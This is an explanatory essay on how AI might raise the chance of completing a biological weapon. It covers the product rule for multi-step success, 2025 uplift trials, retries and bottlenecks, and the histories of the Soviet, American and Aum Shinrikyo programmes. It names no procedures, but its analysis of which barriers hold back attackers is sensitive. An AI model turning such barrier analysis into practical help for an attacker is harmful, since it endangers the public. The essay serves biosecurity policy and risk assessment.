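# Step-by-step gains and whole-task success in AI-enabled biological risk

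## What the compounding argument says about AI and biological weapons

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text that includes scientific papers and books. The models can therefore answer questions about biology, and some answers might help a person make a dangerous pathogen. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test their models for this risk. They want to know how much more likely a person is to complete a biological weapon with a model's help than with the internet alone.

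Two results from 2025 seem to conflict. According to Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists early that year on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Righetti and other researchers ran an eight-week study in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the share of people who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between the two groups (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). Most of the biologists and forecasters who made predictions beforehand had expected AI to help more.

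The compounding argument is one way to reconcile the two results.

### The argument

A biological attack takes many steps, and failing any required one means the whole attempt fails. Suppose there are ten required steps, and a person who reaches any one of them has an 80% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all ten is then about 11%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 95%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 60%. An increase of less than a fifth at each step therefore makes overall success more than five times as likely.

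When the chance of success at each step is lower, gains on individual steps are hard to see in the overall result. Abi Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps with a 50% chance each, which together give less than a 1% chance of success. Someone with those odds could get noticeably better at several steps and still almost never finish. The full argument is that small gains on many required steps multiply, so end-to-end success stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. An observer who counted only finished attempts would miss the earlier progress.

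People imply this argument more often than they state it. Olvera explicitly multiplies the odds of each step, but as reassurance, arguing that if AI helps with some steps and the others stay hard, the overall odds remain extremely low. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial, also describes success across the core tasks as the product of the success rates on each, but only to explain why one or two lucky participants could swing the total. Hong and colleagues come closer to the worrying side of the argument when they suggest that people who get further through a procedure may be more likely to complete it eventually, but they don't multiply the odds of each step.

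Computer security offers a clearer example of the sudden rise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common rules on when developers should tighten safeguards, treats the first completed run of a 32-step network intrusion exercise as a qualitative change. No model released before 2026 had completed the exercise, but two released in April 2026 did. Nobody has a comparable record of how models perform on biological tasks.

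Whether the argument should reassure or alarm depends on how many of the required steps AI makes easier. The chance of completing the whole task rises steeply only if AI helps with every required step, while Olvera's conclusion holds if AI leaves just a few steps as hard as they were.

### What the studies measure

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's or group's chance of success above what it would be without AI. That baseline matters because people without AI still have search engines, textbooks and videos. Participants in both halves of the 2025 trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

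The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers estimate uplift with randomised trials. They assign access to the AI at random, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. If the groups' results differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, the AI is the likely cause. A null result means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. That is weaker than a finding that AI makes no difference, and it can be much weaker when there are few successes in either group.

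A step is a part of a task that a grader can pass or fail separately. End-to-end success means completing the whole task with every required step passed. In the 2025 trial, this meant passing the cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production tasks. The group with AI did better on most of the smaller steps within those tasks but no better on end-to-end success. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the compounding argument, but it could also arise by chance when numbers are small.

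Most of the concern has been about novices, and the largest laboratory trial studied them. Hong and colleagues admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Experts, meaning people with professional training in the field, are harder to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that two groups of experts are hard to match, because a researcher three years past the doctorate and a laboratory head with twenty years in virology both count as experts but are not interchangeable. The essay proposes having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without, then comparing that expert's two results.

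Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and struggle to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the visual cues that tell a practised worker when a reaction is ready, and the parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, distinguish physical skill with the hands, which a multiple-choice test generally cannot measure. Other tacit knowledge may be more accessible than the name suggests. Jasper Götting, who works at SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the virology test on which o3 did so well, told the magazine Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered pieces of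 information together without years of experience, whereas a language model can.

Part of the gap between how models score on tests and what people achieve with them in the laboratory appears before any lab work begins. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on portions of SecureBio's test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models. Still, it suggests that novices draw on only part of a model's ability, and that an uplift trial measures the person and the model together.

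### Why nobody tests the whole chain

Broadly, an attack runs from planning through acquisition and production to release. Testing all of these stages together would require volunteers to make and release a dangerous pathogen, which no ethics board could approve. Researchers instead test some of the stages, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

For planning, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans, which nobody carried out. For production, the 2025 trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself, in a laboratory the organisers had already equipped, with approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to join into one continuous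 project. They caution against concluding from the results that a participant could set up a working laboratory or carry such a project through alone. Release gets less attention than production, and Götting calls the operational side of bioweapon development "a little less well understood".

Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift if its tasks are too simple, or if it gives participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It may also understate uplift, because real attempts can last far longer than a study and paid volunteers lack an attacker's determination.

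Past biological attacks are also too few to supply the missing figures. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contrasts biology with computer security, where successful and failed attacks make up a huge sample. For biological attacks she counts "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history", too few to tell whether people have been held back by a lack of knowledge or by something else. Nobody therefore knows how many steps a real attack would take for a given person, or the success rate at each, so any figure for the whole chain is partly a judgement about steps that nobody has observed.

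### Three ways to read the evidence

Anthropic most clearly holds the view that null results provide little evidence about future models. A 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, which had a similar design, participants who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical failures, which are errors that graders judged sufficient on their own to make a plan fail. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the earlier null studies as quickly outdated, and adds that they had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and Righetti calls it a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new frontier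 models came out during the trial.

However, the evidence that null results stop holding for newer models comes from written plans. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was co-sponsoring a larger study to find out whether the same was true in the laboratory. That study, the 2025 trial, found no significant gain on the whole task. A person could also defend this view against any null result by pointing to the next model, so the view needs a prediction that could fail. Righetti comes close to offering one. He proposes a trial about every six months, and says the 2025 baseline would help researchers interpret a later gain of, say, 15 percentage points. He also insists that the null result was informative about the models tested, since it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk.

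Olvera argues instead that steps requiring physical work and tacit knowledge limit the whole task, however much AI helps with the others. She grants that AI helps with research and planning. But the later steps need equipment, materials and practical skill, and any of them can be a bottleneck, a step whose low success rate caps that of the whole task. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, similarly warns that unleashing a deadly agent takes much more than having its genetic material. Ho and Berg quote another sceptic, Norwood, who calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". They also report virologists' argument that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

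Ho and Berg accept this only in part. They reply that many people already have access to laboratories, and that expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. Some laboratory evidence supports them. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all participants did surprisingly well at basic procedures, including those without AI, though the pilot had only eight participants. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the internet-only group passed the cell culture task, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

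The models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to an analysis of their exchanges by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often quickly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong. To the extent that wrong answers stopped people, the obstacle was a lack of correct information, which better models could provide. That weakens the claim that physical steps will remain an obstacle however much AI improves. But better advice would not make it easier to get equipment or materials, both of which the 2025 trial supplied.

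Other people expect risk to rise gradually, with no sudden threshold. Few state this view outright, but it follows from their beliefs about who gets help from AI and when. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that experts will be the first to get new capabilities out of a model, followed by people with some training, who will use it to overcome the specific obstacles that stop them, and then by novices. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that AI's help differs between stages of weapons development, and suggests that skills which once served as barriers may become more widespread. If all this is right, the number of capable people will grow a few at a time. Even if each person's chance of success rose steeply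 at some point, those rises would happen at different times, so the overall risk would still rise gradually.

A commenter on the essay objected that novices matter more because there are so many of them. If one person in a million would kill on a vast scale given the chance, the United States has about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but on average only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. The author answered that the first danger comes from people with partial expertise, and that past perpetrators had training. Members with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The disagreement affects when developers should tighten safeguards because, on the gradual view, a developer that waits until novices succeed in a trial will act years after its models began to help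 more capable people.

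## How success rates multiply when every step must succeed

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task with three required steps. If 80% pass the first step, 800 people go on to the second. If half of those pass, 400 reach the third, and if 90% of those pass, 360 people finish. The overall success rate is 36%, which is 80% × 50% × 90%.

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. Write p1 for the success rate at the first step, p2 for the rate at the second step among people who passed the first, and so on up to pn for the last of n steps. The chance P of completing the whole task is then

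P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

If every step has the same success rate p, the formula shortens to P = p^n, where n is the number of steps. Using rates measured separately for each step assumes that the steps are independent, and the formula also assumes that each person gets only one try at each step. Real tasks can violate both assumptions, but the compounding argument relies on this simple case.

### Where the rule comes from

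Engineers have used the product rule since the 1940s. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The first ten V-1s reportedly all failed, either exploding on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician called in to help, worked out that when a system needs all its components to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, so a missile made of good parts can still be unreliable. Engineers now call this rule Lusser's law.

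Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components that each work 99% of the time will work only about 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated how often each component can fail if the missile may fail 5% of the time. The limit is about 1% for a missile with five components and 0.1% for one with 50.

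Carhart's history of the V-2, a rocket with about 30,000 parts, shows how overall success can climb as people fix one fault after another. Only two of the first eighteen worked. The Germans made some 62,000 changes during production, and 75% to 80% of the roughly 2,700 V-2s they eventually fired at London and Antwerp worked. The first test was in July 1942 and the campaign against London began in September 1944, so most of that improvement took little more than two years. The improvement did not fully carry over to the American crews who fired 68 V-2s after the war with help from German technical staff, as only 32 of those worked.

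*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) brought the rule into economics. The title refers to the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Output depends on the workers' skills multiplied together, so small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Leaving capital aside, ten workers with a skill of 0.95 produce about 1.7 times as much as ten workers with a skill of 0.90. Kremer offered this as one reason productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries.

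Kremer's model also implies that improving one step is worth more when the other steps are likely to succeed. Suppose AI raises one step of a ten-step task from a 50% chance of success to certainty. A person with a 90% chance at each of the other nine steps goes from a 19% chance of finishing to 39%. A person with a 50% chance at each of the other nine goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. AI doubles both people's chances, but it adds nearly 200 successes per 1,000 attempts by people like the first and about one per 1,000 by people like the second. This gives some support to the view that AI will matter for experts before it matters for novices, at least if it gives both the same help.

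The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the work. In Kremer's example, a waiter's job could count as one task with a skill of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a skill of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same overall result, because dividing the same work into smaller pieces doesn't make it harder. A task becomes harder when it includes more work that can go wrong. So if someone claims that a biological attack is nearly impossible because it takes 20 steps, we need to know how hard each step is before we can judge the claim.

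### How success rises with skill

The table below gives the chance of completing a whole task for different numbers of steps. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any biological task.

| Success rate at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.10% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.60% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
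| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A person with a 50% chance of success at each step finishes a five-step task about three times in a hundred and a 20-step task about once in a million. With a 99% chance at each step, the same person would finish the 20-step task about four times in five.

When a task has n steps that must all succeed, a small relative gain in every step's success rate produces a relative gain about n times as large in the overall chance of success. If each rate rises by 1% of its value, the overall chance is multiplied by 1.01 once for each step, which makes it 5.1% higher for five steps, 10.5% higher for ten and 22% higher for 20.

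A relative gain of this size can still be hard to notice when overall success is rare. In a ten-step task, increasing the success rate of each step from 50% to 50.5% raises overall success from 0.098% to 0.108%. Increasing it from 90% to 90.9% raises overall success from 34.9% to 38.5%. The relative gain is 10.5% in both cases, but the second adds more than 350 times as many successes for the same number of attempts.

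The product rule directly supports one part of the compounding argument, which is that success on a long task stays near zero over a wide range of skill and then climbs over a narrow one. To bring overall success from 1% to 50%, the success rate at each step has to rise from 40% to 87% if there are five steps, from 63% to 93% if there are ten, and from 79% to 97% if there are 20. The climb therefore starts at a higher per-step success rate in a longer task and takes less improvement at each step, 17 percentage points for 20 steps compared with 47 for five.

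### How success rises over time

Whole-task success can rise steeply with skill but slowly over time, because the timing depends on how quickly people and their AI tools get better at each step. Someone deciding when to tighten safeguards wants to know how many months or years the rise will take.

It helps to write the product rule in terms of failure. For equal steps, P = p^n is the same as

P = exp(−nh)

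where exp is the exponential function and h, the per-step failure rate, is minus the natural logarithm of p. When failure is rare, h is almost the same as the chance of failing a step: at a 95% success rate, h is 0.051. For less reliable steps it is larger than that chance, and at a 50% success rate it is 0.69. Statisticians use the same formula for survival when the hazard rate is constant, meaning that the chance of failing in the next stretch, given success so far, never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies it to AI systems working on software tasks.

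Now suppose h halves at a steady pace. The next table starts with a 50% success rate at each step and shows the overall chance of success after each of seven halvings. These figures are also illustrative.

| Halvings of the failure rate | Success rate at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 71% | 18% | 3.1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 84% | 42% | 18% | 3.1% |
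| 3 | 92% | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 65% | 42% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% | 81% | 65% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The ten-step task goes through the same success rates as the five-step task, but one halving later, and the 20-step task follows one halving after that. Doubling the number of steps therefore delays the rise without making it more sudden.

In this formula, overall success depends only on nh, the number of steps multiplied by the per-step failure rate. Success is 1% when nh is 4.6, 50% when nh is 0.69, and 90% when nh is 0.105. Going from 1% to 50% therefore means cutting nh by a factor of about 6.6, or halving it about 2.7 times. Going from 50% to 90% takes almost the same reduction again. These figures hold for any number of steps, but a longer task starts with a larger nh, and doubling n cancels one halving of h.

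How many months this takes depends on the halving time. Ord uses seven months, based on METR's data on software tasks up to early 2025. At that pace, success would take about 19 months to rise from 1% to 50% and another 19 to reach 90%. If biology followed the same pace, running a trial every six months, as Righetti proposes, would give about three results during the rise from 1% to 50%. Running one every few years could miss that rise entirely.

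The earlier part of the curve is harder to observe because success is still too rare to show up in a trial of ordinary size, even though this is where it grows fastest in relative terms. Each halving of the per-step failure rate replaces the overall success rate with its square root. If people complete a task once in 10,000 attempts, one halving raises that to once in 100, a second to one in ten, and a third to about one in three.

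Scores on individual steps can instead make progress look as if it is slowing down. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how accurate an AI system must be at each step for the length of task it completes half the time to keep doubling. Their formula gives the same per-step success rates as the table above. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points at each step, the next 13, the next 8 and the next 4. A system with 90% accuracy at each step has an even chance of completing between six and seven steps in a row, while one with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 69. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through a task and that the system never corrects its own mistakes.

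However, these timing results depend on steady halving, and skill could improve differently. If the success rate at each step instead rises by five percentage points a year, success on a ten-step task takes about six years to go from 1% to 50%, and a little over one year to go from 50% to 90%. Success on a 20-step task takes about three and a half years to go from 1% to 50%, and about seven months to go from there to 90%. In this case, success on longer tasks does rise more suddenly.

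Steady gains in percentage points are a demanding assumption, though. Going from 50% to 55% in a year removes a tenth of the failures at a step, whereas going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. The share of failures removed each year would have to keep growing, and in many kinds of work the last few errors are the hardest to remove. If each halving of the failure rate took longer than the one before, whole-task success would take longer to rise, and success on longer tasks would rise more slowly, as well as later, than on shorter ones.

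How quickly success will rise therefore depends mainly on how fast people and AI get better at each step. A large number of steps does not establish that the rise will be quick. For biological tasks, nobody has a long enough record to tell which path improvement is following.

### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift, or the risk ratio, is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. When success is rare, the same uplift can be large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

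The 2025 laboratory trial provides a realistic size for the gain at each step. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The uncertainty range is wide. Their model gave a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, and 2.62.

If a task has five steps, each with a 30% success rate, the overall success rate is 0.24%. Multiplying each step's rate by 1.4, to 42%, raises overall success to 1.3%. That is a 5.4-fold gain (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4), but an increase of only about one percentage point.

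If the same five steps each start at 70%, multiplying each rate by 1.4 gives 98%, and overall success rises from 17% to 90%. The relative gain is again 5.4-fold, but the absolute gain is about 74 percentage points.

Harm depends on the absolute increase in the success rate, because multiplying that increase by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. In the 30% example, 1,000 attempts would produce about 13 successes with AI and two or three without it. Ten attempts would probably produce none either way. A government therefore cannot judge how worried to be from a risk ratio alone, since the ratio leaves out both the starting rate and the number of people who try. But if a single success could kill a great many people, an absolute increase of one percentage point might still be serious.

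Risk ratios also have a ceiling, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A person who already succeeds at a step more than 71% of the time cannot improve 1.4-fold, and a team with a 50% chance of completing a whole task can at most double that chance. Experts may therefore show a smaller risk ratio than novices while gaining far more in percentage points, in which case comparing the two groups by ratio alone would understate how much AI helps the experts.

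Applying an estimated gain to several steps in a row compounds its uncertainty. In the 30% example, overall success would be 0.05% if the true gain were 0.74-fold at every step and 30% if it were 2.62-fold. This range is somewhat too wide, because the gain would probably vary from step to step and some of the errors would cancel out. Even so, an estimate that looks modest for one task is a very poor guide to success across five in a row.

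The average gain also may not compound so neatly. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would compound to 2.9-fold, but Hong and colleagues estimated with their model that the gain on the trial's three core tasks together was only 1.32-fold, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 1.42 describes a typical task outside the trial and 1.32 describes three particular tasks within it. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about raising an average single-task gain to a power.

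### What "threshold-like" means

Under the product rule, overall success can rise steeply, but it never jumps. In a ten-step task, raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 96% raises overall success from 60% to 66%, and a gain of one percentage point at every step can never add more than ten points overall. Smaller gains at each step always produce smaller overall gains. These curves therefore have no threshold in the strict sense of a point where the outcome jumps. When people say that AI risk has a threshold, they often mean the steep part of the curve.

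"Threshold-like" is a fair description if it means that overall success changes little as skill improves over a wide range, then rises sharply over a narrow one. Where the threshold lies depends on what level of overall success one considers worrying. In a ten-step task, someone who worries at 1% overall success would put the threshold at a 63% success rate per step, while someone who waits for 50% would put it at 93%. With steady halving, those two points are 2.7 halvings apart, so the choice could change when a developer acts by more than a year.

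A real jump would need some other cause, such as a decision to do things differently. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in a firm whose work is a sequence of required steps. While the division of work between people and AI stays the same, better AI lowers the firm's costs smoothly. But once AI is reliable enough, the firm may do better to change how it works all at once, handing over several neighbouring steps together and having a worker check only the final output. In the paper's example, a data scientist stops checking the data and the analysis separately and reviews only the report that AI produces from them.

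Something similar could happen with biological weapons. Even if AI raised the chance of success on each attempt smoothly, the number of attempts could jump, because people who would not otherwise have tried might do so once they believed AI had made success likely enough. Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary jobs and business processes, where firms respond to costs, so their work shows only that such a jump is possible. Whether it happens would depend on how would-be attackers judge their own chances, which we cannot infer from the success rates at each step.

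## When the multiplication fails: retries, clustered skill and single hard steps

The examples so far assume that people get one try at each step, that those who pass one step are no better than others at the next, and that AI can improve every step. They also assume that each person works alone and knows only one way to do each step. Real attempts will break some of these assumptions, and breaking just one can change the chance of finishing the task by a factor of more than 200.

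### Retries and unnoticed errors

Someone with a 50% chance at each of ten steps finishes about once in 1,000 attempts. If that person can try each step up to three times, all three tries fail only one time in eight, so the chance of getting past a step is 87.5%. The chance of finishing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 26%. With r tries at each of n steps, the formula is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

The benefit depends on how much work a failure destroys. People who can repeat just the failed step will need 20 tries on average to get through all ten, while people who must start over after every failure will need about 2,000. A single failure in biology can waste weeks or months of work, according to *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University and has interviewed former American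 and Soviet bioweapons scientists, also describes researchers who repeat what they think is the same procedure, fail again and again, and then succeed without knowing why.

People can retry a step only if they notice that it failed. Suppose they miss half of all failures, and each missed failure ruins the attempt. With three tries per step, the chance of finishing is then 1.5%, compared with 26% if they notice every failure. Even unlimited tries raise it only to 1.7%. If people notice nine failures in ten, the chance is 15% with three tries per step and 39% with unlimited tries. An AI that only helped people notice their mistakes could therefore make finishing ten times as likely with three tries per step, without making any single try more likely to work.

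Some errors, such as a culture that dies, are obvious at once, but others, such as a sample mix-up, can stay hidden until the finished product fails. Aum Shinrikyo probably made a hidden error. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect went into mass production without evidence that an essential earlier step had worked. AI could make hidden errors more common by giving plausible but wrong answers, as it often did in the 2025 trial. A novice may not be able to tell whether bad advice or clumsy work caused a failure.

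The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. If half the people can always do a step and the other half never can, the pass rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after three. But people can learn from failure, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Fox News' *Study* reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues saw persistence as the key to Aum Shinrikyo's success in making the nerve agent for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. They also noted that trial and error carries risks for terrorists. In the ten-step example, people who kept retrying would always finish eventually if failure carried no risk, but only 61% of the time if each failed try brought a 5% chance of discovery.

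### Clustered skill

Suppose half the people who attempt a ten-step task pass each step 95% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. About 60% of the skilled people finish and almost none of the others do, so 30% of the whole group finish. Raising the average per-step success rate, 72.5%, to the tenth power would give a prediction of 4%.

The product rule still holds here if each rate covers only the people who reached that step. That rate starts at 72.5%, rises to 79% at the second step and reaches 95% by the tenth, because weaker people drop out. The prediction is wrong when everybody is tested on every step separately and the averages are multiplied. The 2025 trial tested its tasks separately, so its overall result depends partly on whether the same people passed several of them. Hidden differences between tasks can mislead researchers studying AI agents in the same way.

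Clustering makes the rise start earlier and go more slowly. Suppose AI halves h, the per-step failure rate in the formula P = exp(−nh), three times for everyone. Each halving replaces the success rate at a step with its square root, so 50% becomes 71%, then 84%, then 92%. The share of the mixed group that finishes goes from 30% to 40%, then 53%, then 68%. In a group where everyone starts at 72.5%, that share goes from 4% to 20%, then 45%, then 67%. Both groups end up with about the same completion rate, but the mixed group has successes from the start and no sharp climb. This supports the gradual view of AI risk, at least if would-be attackers differ as much in skill as the people in this example.

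### Helpers and alternative routes

People can also be good at different steps. Suppose one person passes five of the ten steps 95% of the time and the other five 50% of the time, while a colleague has the opposite strengths. Alone, each has a 2.4% chance of finishing. If each does the steps they are good at, they have a 60% chance of finishing together.

AI could replace a colleague, but only at steps where advice is enough. Attackers may otherwise find it hard to work without colleagues. A former Soviet weapons scientist told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that no single person would have all the expertise an attack requires, so terrorists would have to form a team.

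A second route to the goal also helps, but how much depends on where it branches off. A ten-step task with an 80% chance of success at each step has an 11% chance of success overall. Having a separate ten-step plan of the same difficulty to fall back on raises that to 20%. Having a second way of doing every step, also 80% reliable, raises it to 66%. Programmes that switched from one biological agent to another got the smaller benefit at best. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that expertise with one agent transfers poorly to the next, so those programmes had to start learning again.

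### Single hard steps

Suppose one of the ten steps has a 5% success rate that AI cannot improve. Raising the other nine from 80% to 99% lifts whole-task success nearly sevenfold, from 0.7% to 4.6%, but even perfecting them would only bring it to 5%. Olvera's argument that physical steps limit the whole task relies on such a cap.

The table compares a capped task with two others, all with ten steps. Each step that AI can improve starts with a 50% success rate on a single try. Repeatedly halving h raises that rate to 71%, 84%, 92% and so on. The three-try column assumes that people notice every failure.

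| Halvings of h | One try at each step | Three tries at each step | One try, with one step stuck at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 18% | 96% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 99% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 65% | over 99% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 81% | over 99% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 90% | over 99% | 4.5% |

Retries bring the rise in whole-task success forward by more than two halvings, or about 17 months at the seven-month pace that Ord uses for software tasks. They also make the rise faster, with success going from 1% to 50% in 1.3 halvings with three tries at each step, compared with 2.7 with one. The hard step caps whole-task success at 5%, though three tries at that step would raise the cap to 14%.

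A cap can also make a later rise more sudden. In the bottom row, nine of the steps each succeed 98.9% of the time, but only 4.5% of whole attempts succeed. If a new technology or a skilled helper brought the last step up to the level of the others, the overall success rate would rise to 90%. People can therefore be close to succeeding even when their overall success rate is low, and anyone who relies on a bottleneck for safety needs to keep checking that step.

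### What held back past weapons programmes

The best evidence for a real bottleneck comes from programmes that had money, staff and time and still struggled. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that a programme with the necessary information and expertise can still fail, because it also needs management and working conditions that let people build up, share and use knowledge.

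This can take a long time even for experts. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new weapons facility with leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists from another facility train them, but they still spent about five years learning the work. American scientists, who had no earlier programme to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. In her Hear This Idea interview, she says that only these two countries succeeded, and only to a limited extent. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that developing such a weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

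Secrecy can lower the success rate at many steps at once, while cutting people off from the help that would raise it. Covert programmes keep their people apart to avoid detection, so someone with a problem may never learn that a colleague has the answer. Leaders also choose people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme.

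Bad organisation did not stop the Soviet programme, however. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a scholarly discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, describe how it had rigid planning, shortages and even faked results but still produced agents by the ton. The American programme stayed weak because of poor coordination and low priority. A superpower could make up for a lot of waste with resources that no terrorist group has.

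Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a smaller group that tried to make biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that it failed despite impressive resources, dedicated people and high motivation. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", because the sect probably failed at an early step but would likely have struggled at several later ones too. If a task has three steps with a 5% success rate each, the chance of passing all three is about 0.01%. Perfecting one step raises the chance to 0.25%, and perfecting two raises it only to 5%. In such a task, AI would have to help with every hard step to make much difference.

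Bleek also gives reasons for caution about this example. The sect's bungling seems to have mattered as much as the difficulty of the work, and a more careful group might avoid its mistakes. The sect's members also kept trying after each failure. Finally, the sect was so unusual that lessons from it may not apply to other groups.

People who believe in a bottleneck disagree about which step it is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that knowledge is the main barrier, because materials and equipment have civilian uses and are fairly easy to buy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to laboratories and materials as well as training, and cites estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

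This disagreement matters because AI mainly provides knowledge. If materials are the bottleneck, AI can help only indirectly. However, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, argues that material barriers may shrink as laboratory work becomes easier to automate and outsource. If knowledge is the bottleneck, the cap lasts only as long as that knowledge is too hard to put into words.

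### Can words replace experience?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge gives a false sense of security. They break it into smaller capabilities and claim that language models can explain these in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about their paper, notes that by their definition, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone expresses it.

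Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built the bomb for his 2011 attack without scientific training. He learned from online sources, chose between alternatives and repeatedly dealt with unexpected problems. They claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus.

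But Breivik's work was chemistry, and biology may be different. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that a trained person can make chemical weapons by following the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Aum Shinrikyo offers a rare direct comparison, because the sect killed people with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Breivik is also a single success that Brent and McKelvey chose afterwards, so his example doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

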